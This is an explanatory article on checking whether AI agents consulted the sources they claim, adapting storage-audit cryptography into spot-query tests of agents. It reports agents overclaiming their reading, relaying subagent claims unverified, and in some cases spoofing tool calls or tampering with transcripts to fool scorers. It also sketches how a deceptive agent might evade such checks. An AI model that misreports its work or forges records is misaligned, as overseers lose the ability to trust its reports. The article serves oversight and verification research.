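# Verifying that an AI agent consulted the sources it claims to use

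## What it means for an agent to have consulted a source

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps by calling tools such as file readers, search engines and shells. When it finishes a task, it writes a report that usually includes statements about its own work, such as which files it read and which pages its conclusions rest on. Verifying those statements means finding evidence, beyond the report itself, that the agent consulted the sources it names. Such statements are often unreliable. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) found that agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs on a benchmark of file-review tasks. "Consulted" can mean several things, and evidence that an agent consulted a source in one sense may not show that it did so in the others.

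### A review of 100 files

Suppose a company asks an agent to review the 100 files of a billing service before a release. The agent later reports that it has read all 100 files and found two defects.

The model inside an agent only produces text. To open a file, it writes a tool call, a structured request to read a file or run a command. A program around the model, the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the context, which is all the text the model receives as input when it writes its next words. The model keeps nothing between steps, so the harness sends the full context again each time it calls the model, as *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains. If a file's text is missing from the context, the model can only rely on its training and guess. The log of tool calls, results and messages is the transcript. When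 the transcript shows that the agent did not do work it reports, the report is an overclaim, whatever the reason.

The agent may also delegate the reading, giving ten files each to ten subagents, which are agents with their own contexts. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the parent agent then receives one text result from each subagent and sees none of the tool calls behind it, according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*. The 100 files may therefore be spread across ten contexts, with none in the context that produces the final report. Smyth and colleagues credit a run with a file if either the main agent or a subagent read from it. That is a sensible rule for deciding whether the work was done, but it does not show that the parent had good grounds for saying it was. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026) examined 554 subagent runs in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*. In 98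 of them, the subagent passed nothing on, and whatever wrote the final verdict could not distinguish this from the subagent having found nothing.

### Fetched, in context, used

Consulting a source can be divided into three levels. An agent has *fetched* a source when a tool has returned it. It has the source *in context* when the text has reached the model's input. It has *used* the source when its answer depended on it.

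Many sources in agents' reports never reach the lowest level, because a search tool that returns titles and short excerpts lets an agent cite a page without opening it. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) counted how many of the pages that research agents cited they had also opened. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had opened 95 of 496, and worked mostly from excerpts with a median length of 585 characters. Claude Sonnet 5 had opened 34 of 1,458. The Sonnet figure probably understates what the model saw, because Anthropic's search tool delivers page content in encrypted form and the researchers could not tell how much of it reached the model. *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (Li and Zhao, 2026) gave a search agent 540 questions, each asking for a particular scientific paper. With keyword search, the agent answered 277 of them wrongly even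 though the right paper had appeared in the search results, and it had never tried to look inside that paper.

Suppose the agent does open every file. File 88 of the billing service is very long, and its defect is near the end. Claude Code's file reader returns only the first page of such a file, with a notice that the view is partial, so the call succeeds but the defective line never reaches the model. Or suppose the agent prints all 100 files with a single shell command to save time. Once the output passes roughly 30,000 characters, Claude Code saves it to disk and gives the model the file's location and a short preview from the start. The transcript then shows a successful command covering all 100 files, though the model's context may hold only a few paragraphs of file 1.

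How often this happens depends on the harness. Sehgal and colleagues studied an agent that diagnoses faults from records of Linux kernel activity. Over 720 runs, its harness cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results before the model saw them, although the largest prompt filled less than 6% of the available window. The harness cut each result at a fixed length, so whether a field reached the model depended on its position. In the cut results, one field reached the model in 99.3% of calls and another in 4.7%. They studied only one harness, which they had written themselves, but two of the seven agent frameworks they surveyed also cut output by position. They warn that a run log records what a tool delivered, which may be less than what it produced.

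*TurnCost* (2026) found far less truncation in 600 coding-agent runs, where 0.92% of tool outputs carried a truncation marker. But 367 of the runs contained at least one such output, and a claim about a whole review depends on the whole run. If each read independently has a 0.92% chance of being truncated, an agent that reads 100 files has about a 60% chance of missing part of at least one.

Claude Code's WebFetch tool gives a web page and a question to a small, fast model, and the main model usually receives that model's answer instead of the page. Anthropic calls the tool "lossy by design". The small model may answer that the page does not mention something only because the question did not ask about it.

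Coverage, the share of the required files or lines whose text reached the agent's context, therefore depends on the unit counted. Smyth and colleagues count a file as touched once the agent has seen a single line that occurs in no other file, so file 88 would pass. Claude Code requires some models to read a file before they edit it, so Anthropic has had to decide what counts as reading. A partial view does not count, but a grep search within a single file does, even though it returns only the matching lines.

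Text can also be in the agent's context without affecting its output. For example, an agent might load a file of old release notes and write the same report it would have written without them. Park and colleagues give a rough measure of how common this is. In their benchmark runs, agents later referred to 27% of the tokens (word fragments) that tools had returned, and never referred to 36% of tool outputs. They counted a line as referred to if a value from it, such as a path or a number, reappeared in the agent's messages, commands or reasoning. That test seems too strict for a review, because a careful reader who finds nothing wrong in a file has no reason to mention its contents. The file still mattered, because a defect in it would have changed the report.

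A better test is to change the source and see whether the answer changes. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested three agents on 43 cases, making one decisive record unavailable in each. Without that record, the agents were 37 to 45 percentage points less likely to act, but they still acted in about half of the episodes. If an agent acts without the decisive record, it is hard to attribute the same action to the record when it is available. However, this test requires running the agent again with changed sources, so it suits a laboratory better than a user with one finished report.

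### Correct, supported, consulted

Someone deciding whether to trust the review might ask whether its statements are correct, whether the files it cites support them, or whether the agent consulted those files. A statement can be correct and supported by the cited file even if the agent never opened that file. Suppose file 12 is called LICENSE-MIT and contains the MIT License, a short text that many software projects include. The agent could correctly write that file 12 permits commercial use by relying only on the file's name and general knowledge.

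An agent can cite a document without having used it even when the document is open. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, imagine a model that is asked for the capital of Germany and has a document in context stating that it is Berlin. The model answers "Berlin" and cites the document. It may have drawn on the document, or it may have known the answer from training and added the citation afterwards because the document matched. They call the second case post-rationalization, and the output is identical in both. They count a citation as faithful only if the document supports the statement and causally influenced it.

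Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found a way to detect some post-rationalized citations, which a model attaches to an answer it did not get from the cited source. In one example, a small open-weight model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words of the model's answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still in the context. Between 9% and 15% of the tested citations moved like this on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 3% did on a set drawn from the wider web. The model dates from 2024 and has only 7 billion parameters, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems.

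A correct answer alone is even weaker evidence that an agent consulted a source. In *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, Roh and Han (2026) isolated 215 questions from the benchmark HotpotQA on which an agent had searched, seen short excerpts and answered without opening any passages. The agent was right 58.1% of the time, so a grader checking only its answers would have passed more than half of them. Forcing it to read before answering raised its accuracy by 14.9 points.

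Consulting a source doesn't guarantee that an agent will be correct. An agent reviewing a file can read every line and still miss a defect. Proof that it read the file would rule out only one explanation for a bad review.

### Who has to convince whom

In cryptography, the prover is the party that must show something, and the verifier is the party that checks it. In the billing review, the agent is the prover to begin with. How strong a check needs to be depends on what the agent will do to get past it.

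A careless prover loses count of the files, ignores a notice that its view was partial, or repeats what a subagent told it. Anthropic acknowledges, in a passage that Smyth and colleagues quote, that its model Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Even a simple check will often expose these errors, because a careless prover isn't trying to evade it.

A prover trained to look finished is a harder case. Smyth and colleagues suggest how training might produce one. On easy tasks, an agent does the work and reports it done. As tasks grow long and tedious, the work takes more effort but claiming to have done it does not, and a grader who sees only a convincing summary gives the same reward either way. They did not test this explanation, though they note that OpenAI traced its earlier model o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded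 attempts that looked successful. Khan and Bhuyan compared their base model with three search agents that other groups had trained from it by rewarding correct answers. The agents' citations were no more faithful than the base model's, which fits the broader point that training improves what the reward measures. If a check became part of its training, such an agent would probably learn to pass it, by reading if that is the easiest way and by plausible guessing if it is not.

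A deliberately deceptive prover might try to defeat the check by reading only the passages it expects questions about, or by forging the record. There is already some evidence of forgery. During the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, agents that expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts tested ways to tamper with them. The evaluator METR, whose findings Smyth and colleagues cite, found clear evidence of spoofed tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

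Someone checking an agent's claim may have to doubt other parties as well as the agent. If the company runs the harness on its own machines, it holds the transcript and needs to distrust only the agent. If the model provider runs both the model and the tools, the company has to trust the provider's account of what happened, and sometimes the provider gives hardly any. Singha Roy and colleagues could not measure how many cited pages Google's Gemini Deep Research had opened, because the service returns a finished report with links and no record of its browsing. A third party is in an even weaker position. For example, a bank that wants to buy the billing service may receive a certificate that an agent reviewed all 100 files. The company benefits from that statement, and the provider may too. Either might be able to edit a log, so the bank needs evidence that neither could have made up.

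### Four approaches

After an agent says that it has read the files, a verifier can ask it about randomly chosen passages, much as a client audits a remote server to check that it is storing the client's data. The verifier can also compare the agent's claims with the tool calls and results logged in the transcript. A verifier who doubts the log can ask for receipts, which are signed records, made outside the model, that a tool ran and what it returned. The most demanding approach requires whoever ran the model to prove that this model, given this input, produced this report.

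## How storage audits prove that a server holds a file

Cryptographers developed random questioning to check a different kind of claim, that a server still holds a file. A client may store a large file on a remote server, delete its own copy and not need the file for years. In the meantime, it wants to know that the server still has the file, without downloading all of it. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) describes how a server can prove that it possesses a file. *PORs* (Juels and Kaliski, 2007) describes a proof of retrievability, which aims to show that the client could get the entire file back.

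In a longer version of their paper, *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, Ateniese and colleagues point out that a storage provider could delete files that nobody opens and resell the space. It could also lose data by accident and hide the loss to protect its reputation. If the client learns that the file is missing only when it requests it, it is too late.

The simplest check would use a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. The client could keep the hash and ask the server to compute it again, but a server that had computed it once could store the answer and delete the file. Juels and Kaliski describe a fix in which the client mixes a secret key into the hash and reveals the key only when it runs a check. The server can't compute the answer in advance, but the client needs a new key and a new stored hash for every check, and the server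 has to read the whole file each time. A client that had kept its own copy could instead request random blocks and compare them with that copy.

### One audit, step by step

*Compact Proofs of Retrievability* (Shacham and Waters, 2008) describes a scheme whose arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. The client is the verifier and the server is the prover. Before uploading the file, the client cuts it into blocks and treats each block as a number, mᵢ. All the arithmetic is modulo a large prime p, which means dividing each result by p and keeping the remainder.

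The client chooses a secret number α and a secret key. From the key and a block's position i, it computes a mask rᵢ, a number that looks random to anyone without the key. It then gives each block a tag:

σᵢ = rᵢ + α · mᵢ (mod p)

The client uploads the blocks and their tags, and keeps only α and the key. To run an audit, it picks some block numbers at random, picks a random coefficient νᵢ for each, and sends both lists to the server. The server multiplies each requested block by its coefficient and adds up the results. It does the same with the tags:

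μ = Σ νᵢ · mᵢ (mod p)

σ = Σ νᵢ · σᵢ (mod p)

The server returns only μ and σ, one combined block and one combined tag, however many blocks the client asked about. The client computes the masks again from its key and accepts the reply if

σ = α · μ + Σ νᵢ · rᵢ (mod p)

An honest reply always passes. Each tag is a mask plus α times a block, so a weighted sum of tags equals the same weighted sum of masks plus α times the weighted sum of blocks.

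Here is a file of five blocks, with p = 101 and α = 7:

| Block number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents mᵢ | 12 | 45 | 30 | 88 | 5 |
| Secret mask rᵢ | 23 | 64 | 9 | 71 | 50 |
| Tag σᵢ | 6 | 76 | 17 | 81 | 85 |

The tag of block 2, for example, is 64 + 7 × 45 = 379, which reduces to 76 modulo 101. If the client asks about blocks 2 and 4 with coefficients 3 and 10, the server computes μ = 3 × 45 + 10 × 88 = 1,015, which reduces to 5, and σ = 3 × 76 + 10 × 81 = 1,038, which reduces to 28. The client computes 7 × 5 + 3 × 64 + 10 × 71 = 937, which also reduces to 28, and accepts.

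Now suppose the server has lost block 4 but still has all the tags. It puts 0 in place of the missing block and gets μ = 34. The client's side of the equation then comes to 29, which doesn't equal 28, so the client rejects the reply.

To pass with a wrong μ, the server would have to adjust σ by α times the error, which requires knowing α. The tags don't reveal α, because for every possible α, some set of masks would have produced the same tags. A random guess at α would succeed one time in 101 here, and about one time in 10²⁴ with the 80-bit prime that Shacham and Waters treat as typical.

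Paterson, Stinson and Upadhyay (2018) show in *A coding theory foundation for the analysis of general unconditionally secure proof-of-retrievability* that feedback would help a server forge replies. A reply with a wrong μ can pass for only one value of α, so a server that learns whether the client accepted each reply can test the values one by one. In the toy example, at most 100 rejections would reveal α. With an 80-bit prime, a server making a million attempts a second would need tens of billions of years to test every value.

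The random coefficients stop the server from storing sums of blocks in place of the blocks themselves. If the coefficients were always 1, the server could store the sum of blocks 2 and 4, discard both blocks, and still answer a challenge about that pair. Ateniese and colleagues offered a faster version of their scheme with this weakness, and they acknowledged that it proves possession only of the sum. They argued that cheating would be impractical because, with 1,000 blocks and 101 blocks per challenge, a server would have to store about 10¹⁴⁰ different sums. Shacham and Waters then found an attack on a very similar scheme that let a cheating server pass almost 9% of audits while using no more storage than an honest one. In the longer version of their paper, Ateniese and colleagues replied that the attack doesn't carry over directly to their scheme if the number of sampled blocks is odd,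 though they didn't rule out other attacks.

A client can also audit a file without secret tags, using a Merkle tree. The client hashes every block, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until a single hash is left, the root. The root is a commitment, a short value that fixes the data so that nobody can change it unnoticed. The client keeps the root and deletes its copy of the file. When it asks for a random block, the server sends the block together with the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. The client uses these to recompute the root and checks that it matches the one it kept.

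For a file of a million blocks, that takes 20 neighbouring hashes. Anyone with the root can do the check, so the method suits third parties. However, the server has to send the blocks themselves. With 4-kilobyte blocks, a response covering 100 of them is about 470 kilobytes. In the main scheme of Ateniese and colleagues, which combines blocks and tags using RSA arithmetic, the response is 148 bytes for any number of blocks. Juels and Kaliski mention the Merkle tree only in passing, as a less efficient option.

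### How many blocks to sample

An audit covers only the blocks that the client happens to pick. Suppose a share f of the blocks is missing. A randomly chosen block is intact with probability 1 − f. If the client picks c blocks independently, they are all intact with probability (1 − f)^c, and in that case the server passes. The client therefore detects the loss with probability

1 − (1 − f)^c

If 1% of a file's blocks are missing, sampling 300 blocks gives a 95% chance of detecting the loss, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049. Sampling 460 blocks raises the chance to 99%. The formula doesn't include the file's size, so 460 blocks are enough whether the file has 10,000 blocks or a million. Ateniese and colleagues work through the million-block case, a 4-gigabyte file in 4-kilobyte blocks. The client stores about 3 kilobytes and sends a 168-byte challenge. The server stores an extra 128 megabytes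 of tags and reads 460 blocks to produce its reply.

The formula slightly underestimates the chance of detection, because it allows for picking the same block twice, which a sensible client won't do. Ateniese and colleagues derive bounds that put the true chance between 99.0% and 99.2% for 460 samples from 10,000 blocks with 100 missing. The difference matters more in a small collection. If one block out of 100 is missing, checking all 100 is certain to find it, but the formula gives only 63%. When only one block is missing, the chance of detection equals the share of blocks checked, so a client that wants 95% confidence has to check 95 of the 100.

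Detecting smaller losses requires more samples. For a 95% chance of detection, the client needs to sample roughly 3/f blocks, where f is the fraction of the file that is missing. That is 29 blocks when a tenth is missing and 2,995 when a thousandth is. If a single block out of a million is missing, an audit of 460 blocks has a 0.05% chance of detecting the loss, and a year of daily audits has only about a 15% chance.

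Losing even a single block can matter a great deal. Shacham and Waters object to any guarantee that covers only most of a file, and ask how a user would feel about losing 10% of a file of accounting data. In a compressed file, the missing part might be the tables needed to decompress the rest.

### Making small deletions harmless

Error-correcting codes solve this problem by adding redundant blocks, so that the client can recover the file even if some blocks are lost. These schemes use a Reed–Solomon code, which treats the blocks as points on a curve and adds more points from the same curve. In the toy file, blocks 1 and 2 are 12 and 45, which can be the heights of a straight line at positions 1 and 2. The line's height is 78 at position 3 and 111 at position 4, which reduces to 10 modulo 101. The client stores all four numbers on the server. Any two of them determine the line, so the client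 can recover both original blocks even if the server loses any two of the four numbers.

Suppose the client encodes a whole file this way, doubling its size. Any half of the blocks is now enough to rebuild the file, so a server can make it unrecoverable only by deleting more than half. A deletion that large is easy to detect, because each sampled block has a better than even chance of being missing, and 22 samples would all land on surviving blocks less than once in four million audits. The audit is no more sensitive to a single missing block than before, but the client can now rebuild the file without that block.

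Ateniese and colleagues calculate a server's chance of getting away with a deletion as P(damage) × (1 − P(detection)), since the deletion must do damage and also escape the audit. A small deletion is unlikely to do damage, and a large one is likely to be detected. With reasonable settings, they found that adding an error-correcting code lowered the server's chance of success from about 10⁻² to 10⁻¹⁰.

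Encoding a very large file as one unit is slow, so the client divides it into chunks and encodes each separately. In an example from Juels and Kaliski, 223 blocks of data become a chunk of 255, which can be recovered as long as no more than 16 of its blocks are corrupted. But if the server knew which 255 blocks belonged together, it could destroy part of the file by corrupting just 17 of them, and an audit of a file with 150 million blocks would almost never detect the damage. The client therefore encrypts the blocks and shuffles them with a secret key before uploading. The server can't tell which blocks belong together, so any blocks it corrupts are spread randomly across the chunks.

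Reading a shuffled file in its original order requires jumping around the disk and shows the server where the blocks belong. Ateniese and colleagues avoid both problems by leaving the original data in order and hiding only the redundant blocks. In their simulations, this gave an attacker only a slight advantage.

Once the file is encrypted and shuffled, the client can check it without any tags. In Juels and Kaliski's scheme, the client adds sentinels, which are blocks of random data that look exactly like encrypted blocks of the file. Only the client can work out where they are. In an audit, the client names the positions of some sentinels and asks the server for the blocks stored there. The sentinels are unrelated to the file's contents, and are evidence about the file only because a server that deletes blocks can't avoid deleting sentinels at about the same rate.

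If the server flips three random bits, it will probably miss every sentinel. The audit then won't detect the damage, but the error-correcting code will repair it. If the server corrupts 20% of the blocks, the client probably can't recover the file, but each sentinel the client requests has about a one in five chance of exposing the damage, and the client can request hundreds.

Each sentinel works only once, because asking for it reveals its position. For a 2-gigabyte file, Juels and Kaliski suggest a million sentinels and using 1,000 per audit, which is enough for daily audits for almost three years. The code and the sentinels together make the file about 15% larger. If the server corrupts 0.5% of the blocks, the chance that the file becomes unrecoverable is below one in 200,000, and each audit has at least a 71% chance of detecting the corruption. The sampling formula would give 99%, but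 the proven figure is lower because the proof also covers servers that sometimes answer correctly for a damaged block. After 12 audits, the chance of missing the corruption is below one in a million.

The scheme also assumes that the file never changes. If the client later edits a few blocks, the server learns that those blocks aren't sentinels and can delete them with little risk, at least for a while.

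### Rebuilding the file from the answers

A provider might store a file compressed, encrypted or split across many disks, so searching its machines for an exact copy wouldn't settle whether it has the file. Cryptographers instead say that a server holds a file if someone who could run its answering program as often as they liked could rebuild the file from the answers. The rebuilding procedure is called an extractor.

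The extractor of Shacham and Waters sends the program many random challenges and keeps every reply that passes the client's check. Each reply gives an equation about the blocks. In the toy example, the first audit gave 3m₂ + 10m₄ = 5 (mod 101). If a second audit uses coefficients 1 and 2 for the same two blocks, an honest server returns 19, so m₂ + 2m₄ = 19 (mod 101). The only solution to both equations is m₂ = 45 and m₄ = 88, so the two replies are enough to recover both blocks. With enough equations, the extractor recovers a large share of the blocks and uses the error-correcting code to reconstruct the rest.

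The extractor is part of the security proof, and clients don't normally need to run it. If an extractor would succeed against every program that passes often enough, then any program that passes that often must contain the information in the file.

How often a server must pass audits before the file can be extracted from it depends on the code and the number of blocks sampled. Suppose the client needs half of the encoded blocks to rebuild the file. A server that keeps slightly less than half will still pass when every sampled block is one it kept. With 80 sampled blocks, that happens about once in 10²⁴ audits. Shacham and Waters prove that extraction works against any server that passes noticeably more often than this. The extractor can recover the whole file even from a server that passes only one audit in a million, although it needs correspondingly more challenges to do so.

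Such a low pass rate is sufficient because the tags let the extractor recognise and discard wrong replies. Paterson and colleagues worked out the exact threshold for a simpler scheme, in which the server returns one requested block and the extractor cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. If the encoded file has n blocks, and the encodings of any two different files differ in at least d places, extraction always works when the server answers correctly more than 1 − d/2n of the time. With n = 1,000 and d = 200, the threshold is 90%. A server above it gives fewer than 100 wrong blocks, so its answers are closer to the true file's encoding than to any other file's, and the extractor picks the closest one.

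Unlike a real client, the extractor works on a snapshot of the server's program, which it can reset after every question so that the program keeps no record of how much it has already revealed. A real server can keep such a record, and Juels and Kaliski accept that it could pass every audit and then refuse to return the file. They argue that no definition could exclude this without restricting the server's behaviour in some way. Filecoin's report *Proof of Replication* describes the same danger with proofs of possession, where a server could hold the data hostage while its proofs remain valid. It notes that proofs of retrievability address this by leaking pieces of the data, so that a client can rebuild the file from the proofs. The client can do this only while the server keeps answering.

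### What the guarantee depends on

The server must not be able to predict the challenge. If it knew the next blocks and coefficients, it could compute the two numbers in advance, store them and delete the file. In the scheme by Ateniese and colleagues, the client generates fresh random keys for every audit, and these keys determine both the blocks and the coefficients.

The server must also be unable to guess what the missing blocks contain. A correct guess passes just as well as a stored block, and the formal definition of provable data possession makes an explicit exception for it. The exception hardly matters with encrypted data, because a 4-kilobyte block has 2³²⁷⁶⁸ possible values, but it can matter a lot with ordinary data. If every block of a file is the same, a server can keep one copy along with the tags and answer every challenge correctly. Ateniese and colleagues regard this as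 legitimate compression. It is enough for a client who wants to know that the file can be recovered, but the audit shows only that the server can produce each block when asked, not that it kept each one.

Finally, every question has an exact answer. An honest server with an intact file always passes, so a single wrong reply is evidence that something has gone wrong, and the client doesn't have to decide whether an answer is good enough. Exact answers also allow precise probabilities, because the only things left to chance are which blocks the client picks and whether the server guesses a secret.

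An audit shows only what the server can produce at the moment it answers. A server that lost the file on Monday and restored it from a backup on Tuesday will pass on Wednesday. This makes no difference to a client who only wants the file back, but it would matter when checking an agent's claim that it read a file before writing its report.

An audit also doesn't show where the data came from. *Multi-prover Proof-of-Retrievability* (Paterson, Stinson and Upadhyay, 2016) considers a client that stores data with several servers. One server could keep everything while the others forward their challenges to it and pass back its replies. If the client pays for three copies on three servers, all three could then pass even though only one copy exists. To prove anything about the separate servers, the paper has to assume that they don't communicate once the audits begin.

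A time limit helps somewhat. Juels and Kaliski suggest counting a block as missing if the server can't read it within an agreed time, allowing for network delays. This would expose a provider that had moved the file to slow tape storage, but not one that fetched the blocks from a nearby machine over a fast connection.

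## The case for questioning the agent about what it read

Once an agent says it has read all 100 files of the billing service, a verifier can try the same approach by asking it about randomly chosen passages. An agent with the files in its context should answer nearly all of these questions correctly. An agent that skipped half of the files will have to guess on about half of them.

The verifier needs only a copy of the files and a way to send the agent messages. It doesn't need the transcript, the model's weights or the provider's help, so it can question a closed model as easily as an open one. Spot queries also test the model rather than the software around it. If the harness cut file 88 after the first page, the agent won't know what the last page contains, whatever the transcript records. Forging tool calls won't help the agent, because a forged record of reading a file doesn't contain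 the file's text.

Asking the agent whether it read the files is a much weaker check than asking about their contents. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *An agent's account of its own work is not evidence*, describes 160 runs in which the agents' reports never signalled a problem, even when an agent had undone its own work and then announced success. Such reports can still be useful. When the author cut off the session halfway through the task, one model, Mistral Small, reported the problem honestly in 18 of 20 runs. In *Designing an agent reading test*, Carey (2026) warns that agents who see a scoring rubric will "find a way to say yes" when asked if they met it. Her test therefore has agents answer questions about web pages and scores the answers with a separate form.

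Researchers check human readers in much the same way. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants read three articles on a web page that blocked copying and showed only part of the text at a time. After each article they answered three questions without being able to go back, and the researchers filtered participants by their total score on the nine questions.

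### Spot queries, step by step

A full protocol for an agent could have six steps:

1. The verifier publishes a commitment to the source, such as the root of a Merkle tree built over all the files.
2. The agent does its work and reports what it has read.
3. The verifier takes away the agent's tools.
4. The verifier draws passages at random from the committed source.
5. The agent answers one question about each passage.
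6. The verifier counts the correct answers and compares the total with a pass mark chosen in advance.

The commitment settles which text the questions are about. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant for academic groups, shows what can go wrong without one. A model that has to supply a document's identifier but doesn't know it makes up a plausible one. The assistant may then read the wrong document and quote it accurately without triggering any warning. Questions about the committed source would reveal the mistake.

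Sources also change. The documentation of Readproof, a tool that records which version of each document an agent fetched, gives the example of a policy whose refund period changes from 30 days to 14. An agent that read the old version would truthfully answer 30 and fail a question written from the new version.

Taking away the agent's tools before questioning it prevents late reading, in which the agent opens a passage only after someone asks about it. *You don't need long context* (2026) instructs an agent to search a document for the names and claims that each answer option depends on, then read only the text around the matches, at most 8,000 characters at a time. An agent that had read nothing could probably answer most spot queries by searching in the same way.

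Having to switch off the agent's tools during questioning weakens the argument that questioning needs no special access, because the verifier must either run the harness or trust whoever does. If a hosted research service accepts only messages, a customer can ask it questions but can't stop it from looking up the answers.

The verifier should list the passages before the agent starts work, but draw from the list only after the agent has reported. It also has to choose whether to draw by file or by line. If it draws by file, a ten-line file is as likely to be picked as the very long file 88. If it draws by line, most questions will be about the long files. If subagents did the reading, the verifier has to question them instead of the parent, or an agent that delegated the work properly would fail.

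### How often an agent would pass

The result depends on two properties of the model and the questions. The recall rate, r, is how often the model answers correctly when the passage is in its context. The closed-book rate, g, is how often it answers correctly when it has not been given the source. A verifier can estimate both beforehand by asking the same model the questions with and without the source.

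Suppose the agent has read a share ρ of the source. A randomly drawn passage is one that it read with probability ρ, in which case it answers correctly with probability r. With probability 1 − ρ, it did not read the passage and answers correctly with probability g. The chance that any one answer is correct is therefore

p = ρr + (1 − ρ)g

Now take 20 questions with four options each and a pass mark of 17. Let r be 0.95 and let g be 0.25, which is what blind guessing would achieve. If the verifier draws each passage independently, the agent passes with probability

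Σ (20 choose k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 17 to 20

| Share read (ρ) | Chance that each answer is correct (p) | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 98.4% |
| 90% | 88% | 79% |
| 75% | 77.5% | 31% |
| 50% | 60% | 1.6% |
| 0% | 25% | 3 in 100 million |

The test easily distinguishes an agent that read everything from one that read half, but an agent that skipped a tenth of the source passes about 80% of the time. A longer test catches more of these agents. With 100 questions and a pass mark of 92, an agent that read everything passes 94% of the time, and one that skipped a tenth passes 14%.

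Many real overclaims are large enough for 20 questions to expose. In one run that Smyth and colleagues describe, Claude Sonnet 5 had to review 240 files of mathematical proofs. It opened one file, saw 0.3% of the lines and reported reading all 240 in full. On the assumptions above, it would almost certainly have failed the test. In another run, an agent reported covering 519 files but had never opened 413 of them, including two that contained defects it missed. Even if it had read the other 106 completely, it would have passed a test that sampled questions by file only about once in 28,000 attempts.

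A verifier can also write the formula as p = g + ρ(r − g) and use it to estimate coverage from a score. If an agent answers 12 of 20 questions correctly, its score of 0.6 suggests that it read (0.6 − 0.25) / (0.95 − 0.25), or half, of the source. With so few questions the estimate is rough, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

The test's usefulness depends on the gap between r and g. If the questions were easy enough to guess that g was 0.6, an agent that had read half the source would pass 31% of the time instead of 1.6%. If g were equal to r, the score would give no information about whether the agent had read the source.

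### What carries over from storage audits

Unpredictable challenges carry over most easily. The verifier can pick passages at random each time, so an agent can't predict which ones will come up. It might still learn what kinds of question to expect. If every question is about a number or a heading, an agent trained against the test could learn to read only those.

Expecting a test can also change how much the agent reads. Carey observes that agents retry more and scan more carefully when they recognise an evaluation. A company that only wants its files read might welcome this and announce the test, but a researcher measuring how agents normally behave would need to hide it.

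A verifier can fail a server for one wrong reply, but that standard would be too strict for an agent. An agent that has read everything and has a recall rate of 95% answers all 20 questions correctly only 36% of the time. The verifier therefore has to tolerate some mistakes, which also lets some agents that skipped material pass.

The recall rate varies between models. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) gave eight language models 100 short reports, each with one question. With the report available, the models answered 772 of the 800 questions correctly, but individual models scored from 85% to 100%. A model with 85% recall that had read everything would score at least 17 out of 20 only 65% of the time, so a single pass mark for all models would be unfair to those with lower recall. Two of the failures came from a safety filter that stopped Claude Haiku 5.5 from answering questions about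 food safety, not from poor recall. The reports had a median length of about 820 words, far less than an agent would read in a review of 100 files, so these scores may be too optimistic for long tasks.

Text is also easier to guess than encrypted data. An agent that guesses blindly on a four-option question has a one in four chance of being right, and familiar names, coding conventions and general knowledge can improve its odds.

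The compact replies used in a storage audit don't work here either, because any program that has the data can compute them. An agent with a shell could hash all 100 files with one command, and the model would see only the hashes. A correct file hash shows that a tool processed the bytes, not that the model read them. Without its tools, the model would probably get the arithmetic wrong even if it had read every line. The verifier therefore has to ask about the contents in ordinary language. To do this, it needs its own copy of the source and an answer key, and any mistakes in the key will lower the scores of honest agents.

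Reading files has no equivalent of error-correcting codes, which let a storage client rebuild a few missing blocks from the rest. If the agent skips file 88 of 100, it can't find a defect in that file by reading the other 99.

Small omissions still do damage, and a short test rarely finds them. If an agent skips one file out of 240, a test of 20 questions, each about a different file, will cover the skipped file only about 8% of the time. Even then, the agent has a one in four chance of guessing correctly, and if the pass mark is 17, a single wrong answer won't fail it. Skipping the file lowers the agent's chance of passing from 98.4% to 98.1%.

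### Copying the session

An agent is easier to audit than a server in one respect. Whoever holds the model's context can save the session at the end of the review and put each question to a fresh copy, so that no copy can pick up hints from the other questions. The extractor in the storage proofs similarly resets the server after every question, but no real client can do that.

This makes it practical to question the agent about everything instead of a sample. For 240 files, the verifier could ask ten questions about each, using a separate copy of the agent for each question, and flag any file with fewer than seven correct answers. With the same recall and closed-book rates as before, it would flag a skipped file 99.6% of the time. It would wrongly flag about one in a thousand of the files the agent had read, or about one file in every four such reviews, and could settle those cases with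 ten more questions.

That comes to 2,400 questions, each asked of a model with the whole session in its context, so the cost could be considerable. The verifier also needs the saved session, or a service that can duplicate it. A verifier who has the session could search it for the text of the files instead of questioning the model.

### Planted markers

A verifier can imitate the sentinels of Juels and Kaliski by planting markers in a text, such as a random string in a comment, and later asking the agent to report them. An agent that hasn't seen a marker of b random bits has a 2⁻ᵇ chance of guessing it. Five random hexadecimal characters contain 20 bits, so a guess succeeds about once in a million attempts.

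The verifier doesn't have to store a list of markers. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) describes how an organisation can compute a 128-bit marker for each file from the file's identifier and a single secret key:

marker = first 16 bytes of HMAC-SHA256(key, file identifier)

HMAC-SHA256 is a hash that nobody can compute without the key. The organisation holds the key, so it can recompute any marker when it needs to check one. These markers are hidden and are meant to detect when someone uploads a protected document to an AI service. A marker that tests whether an agent read a document would have to be visible to the model.

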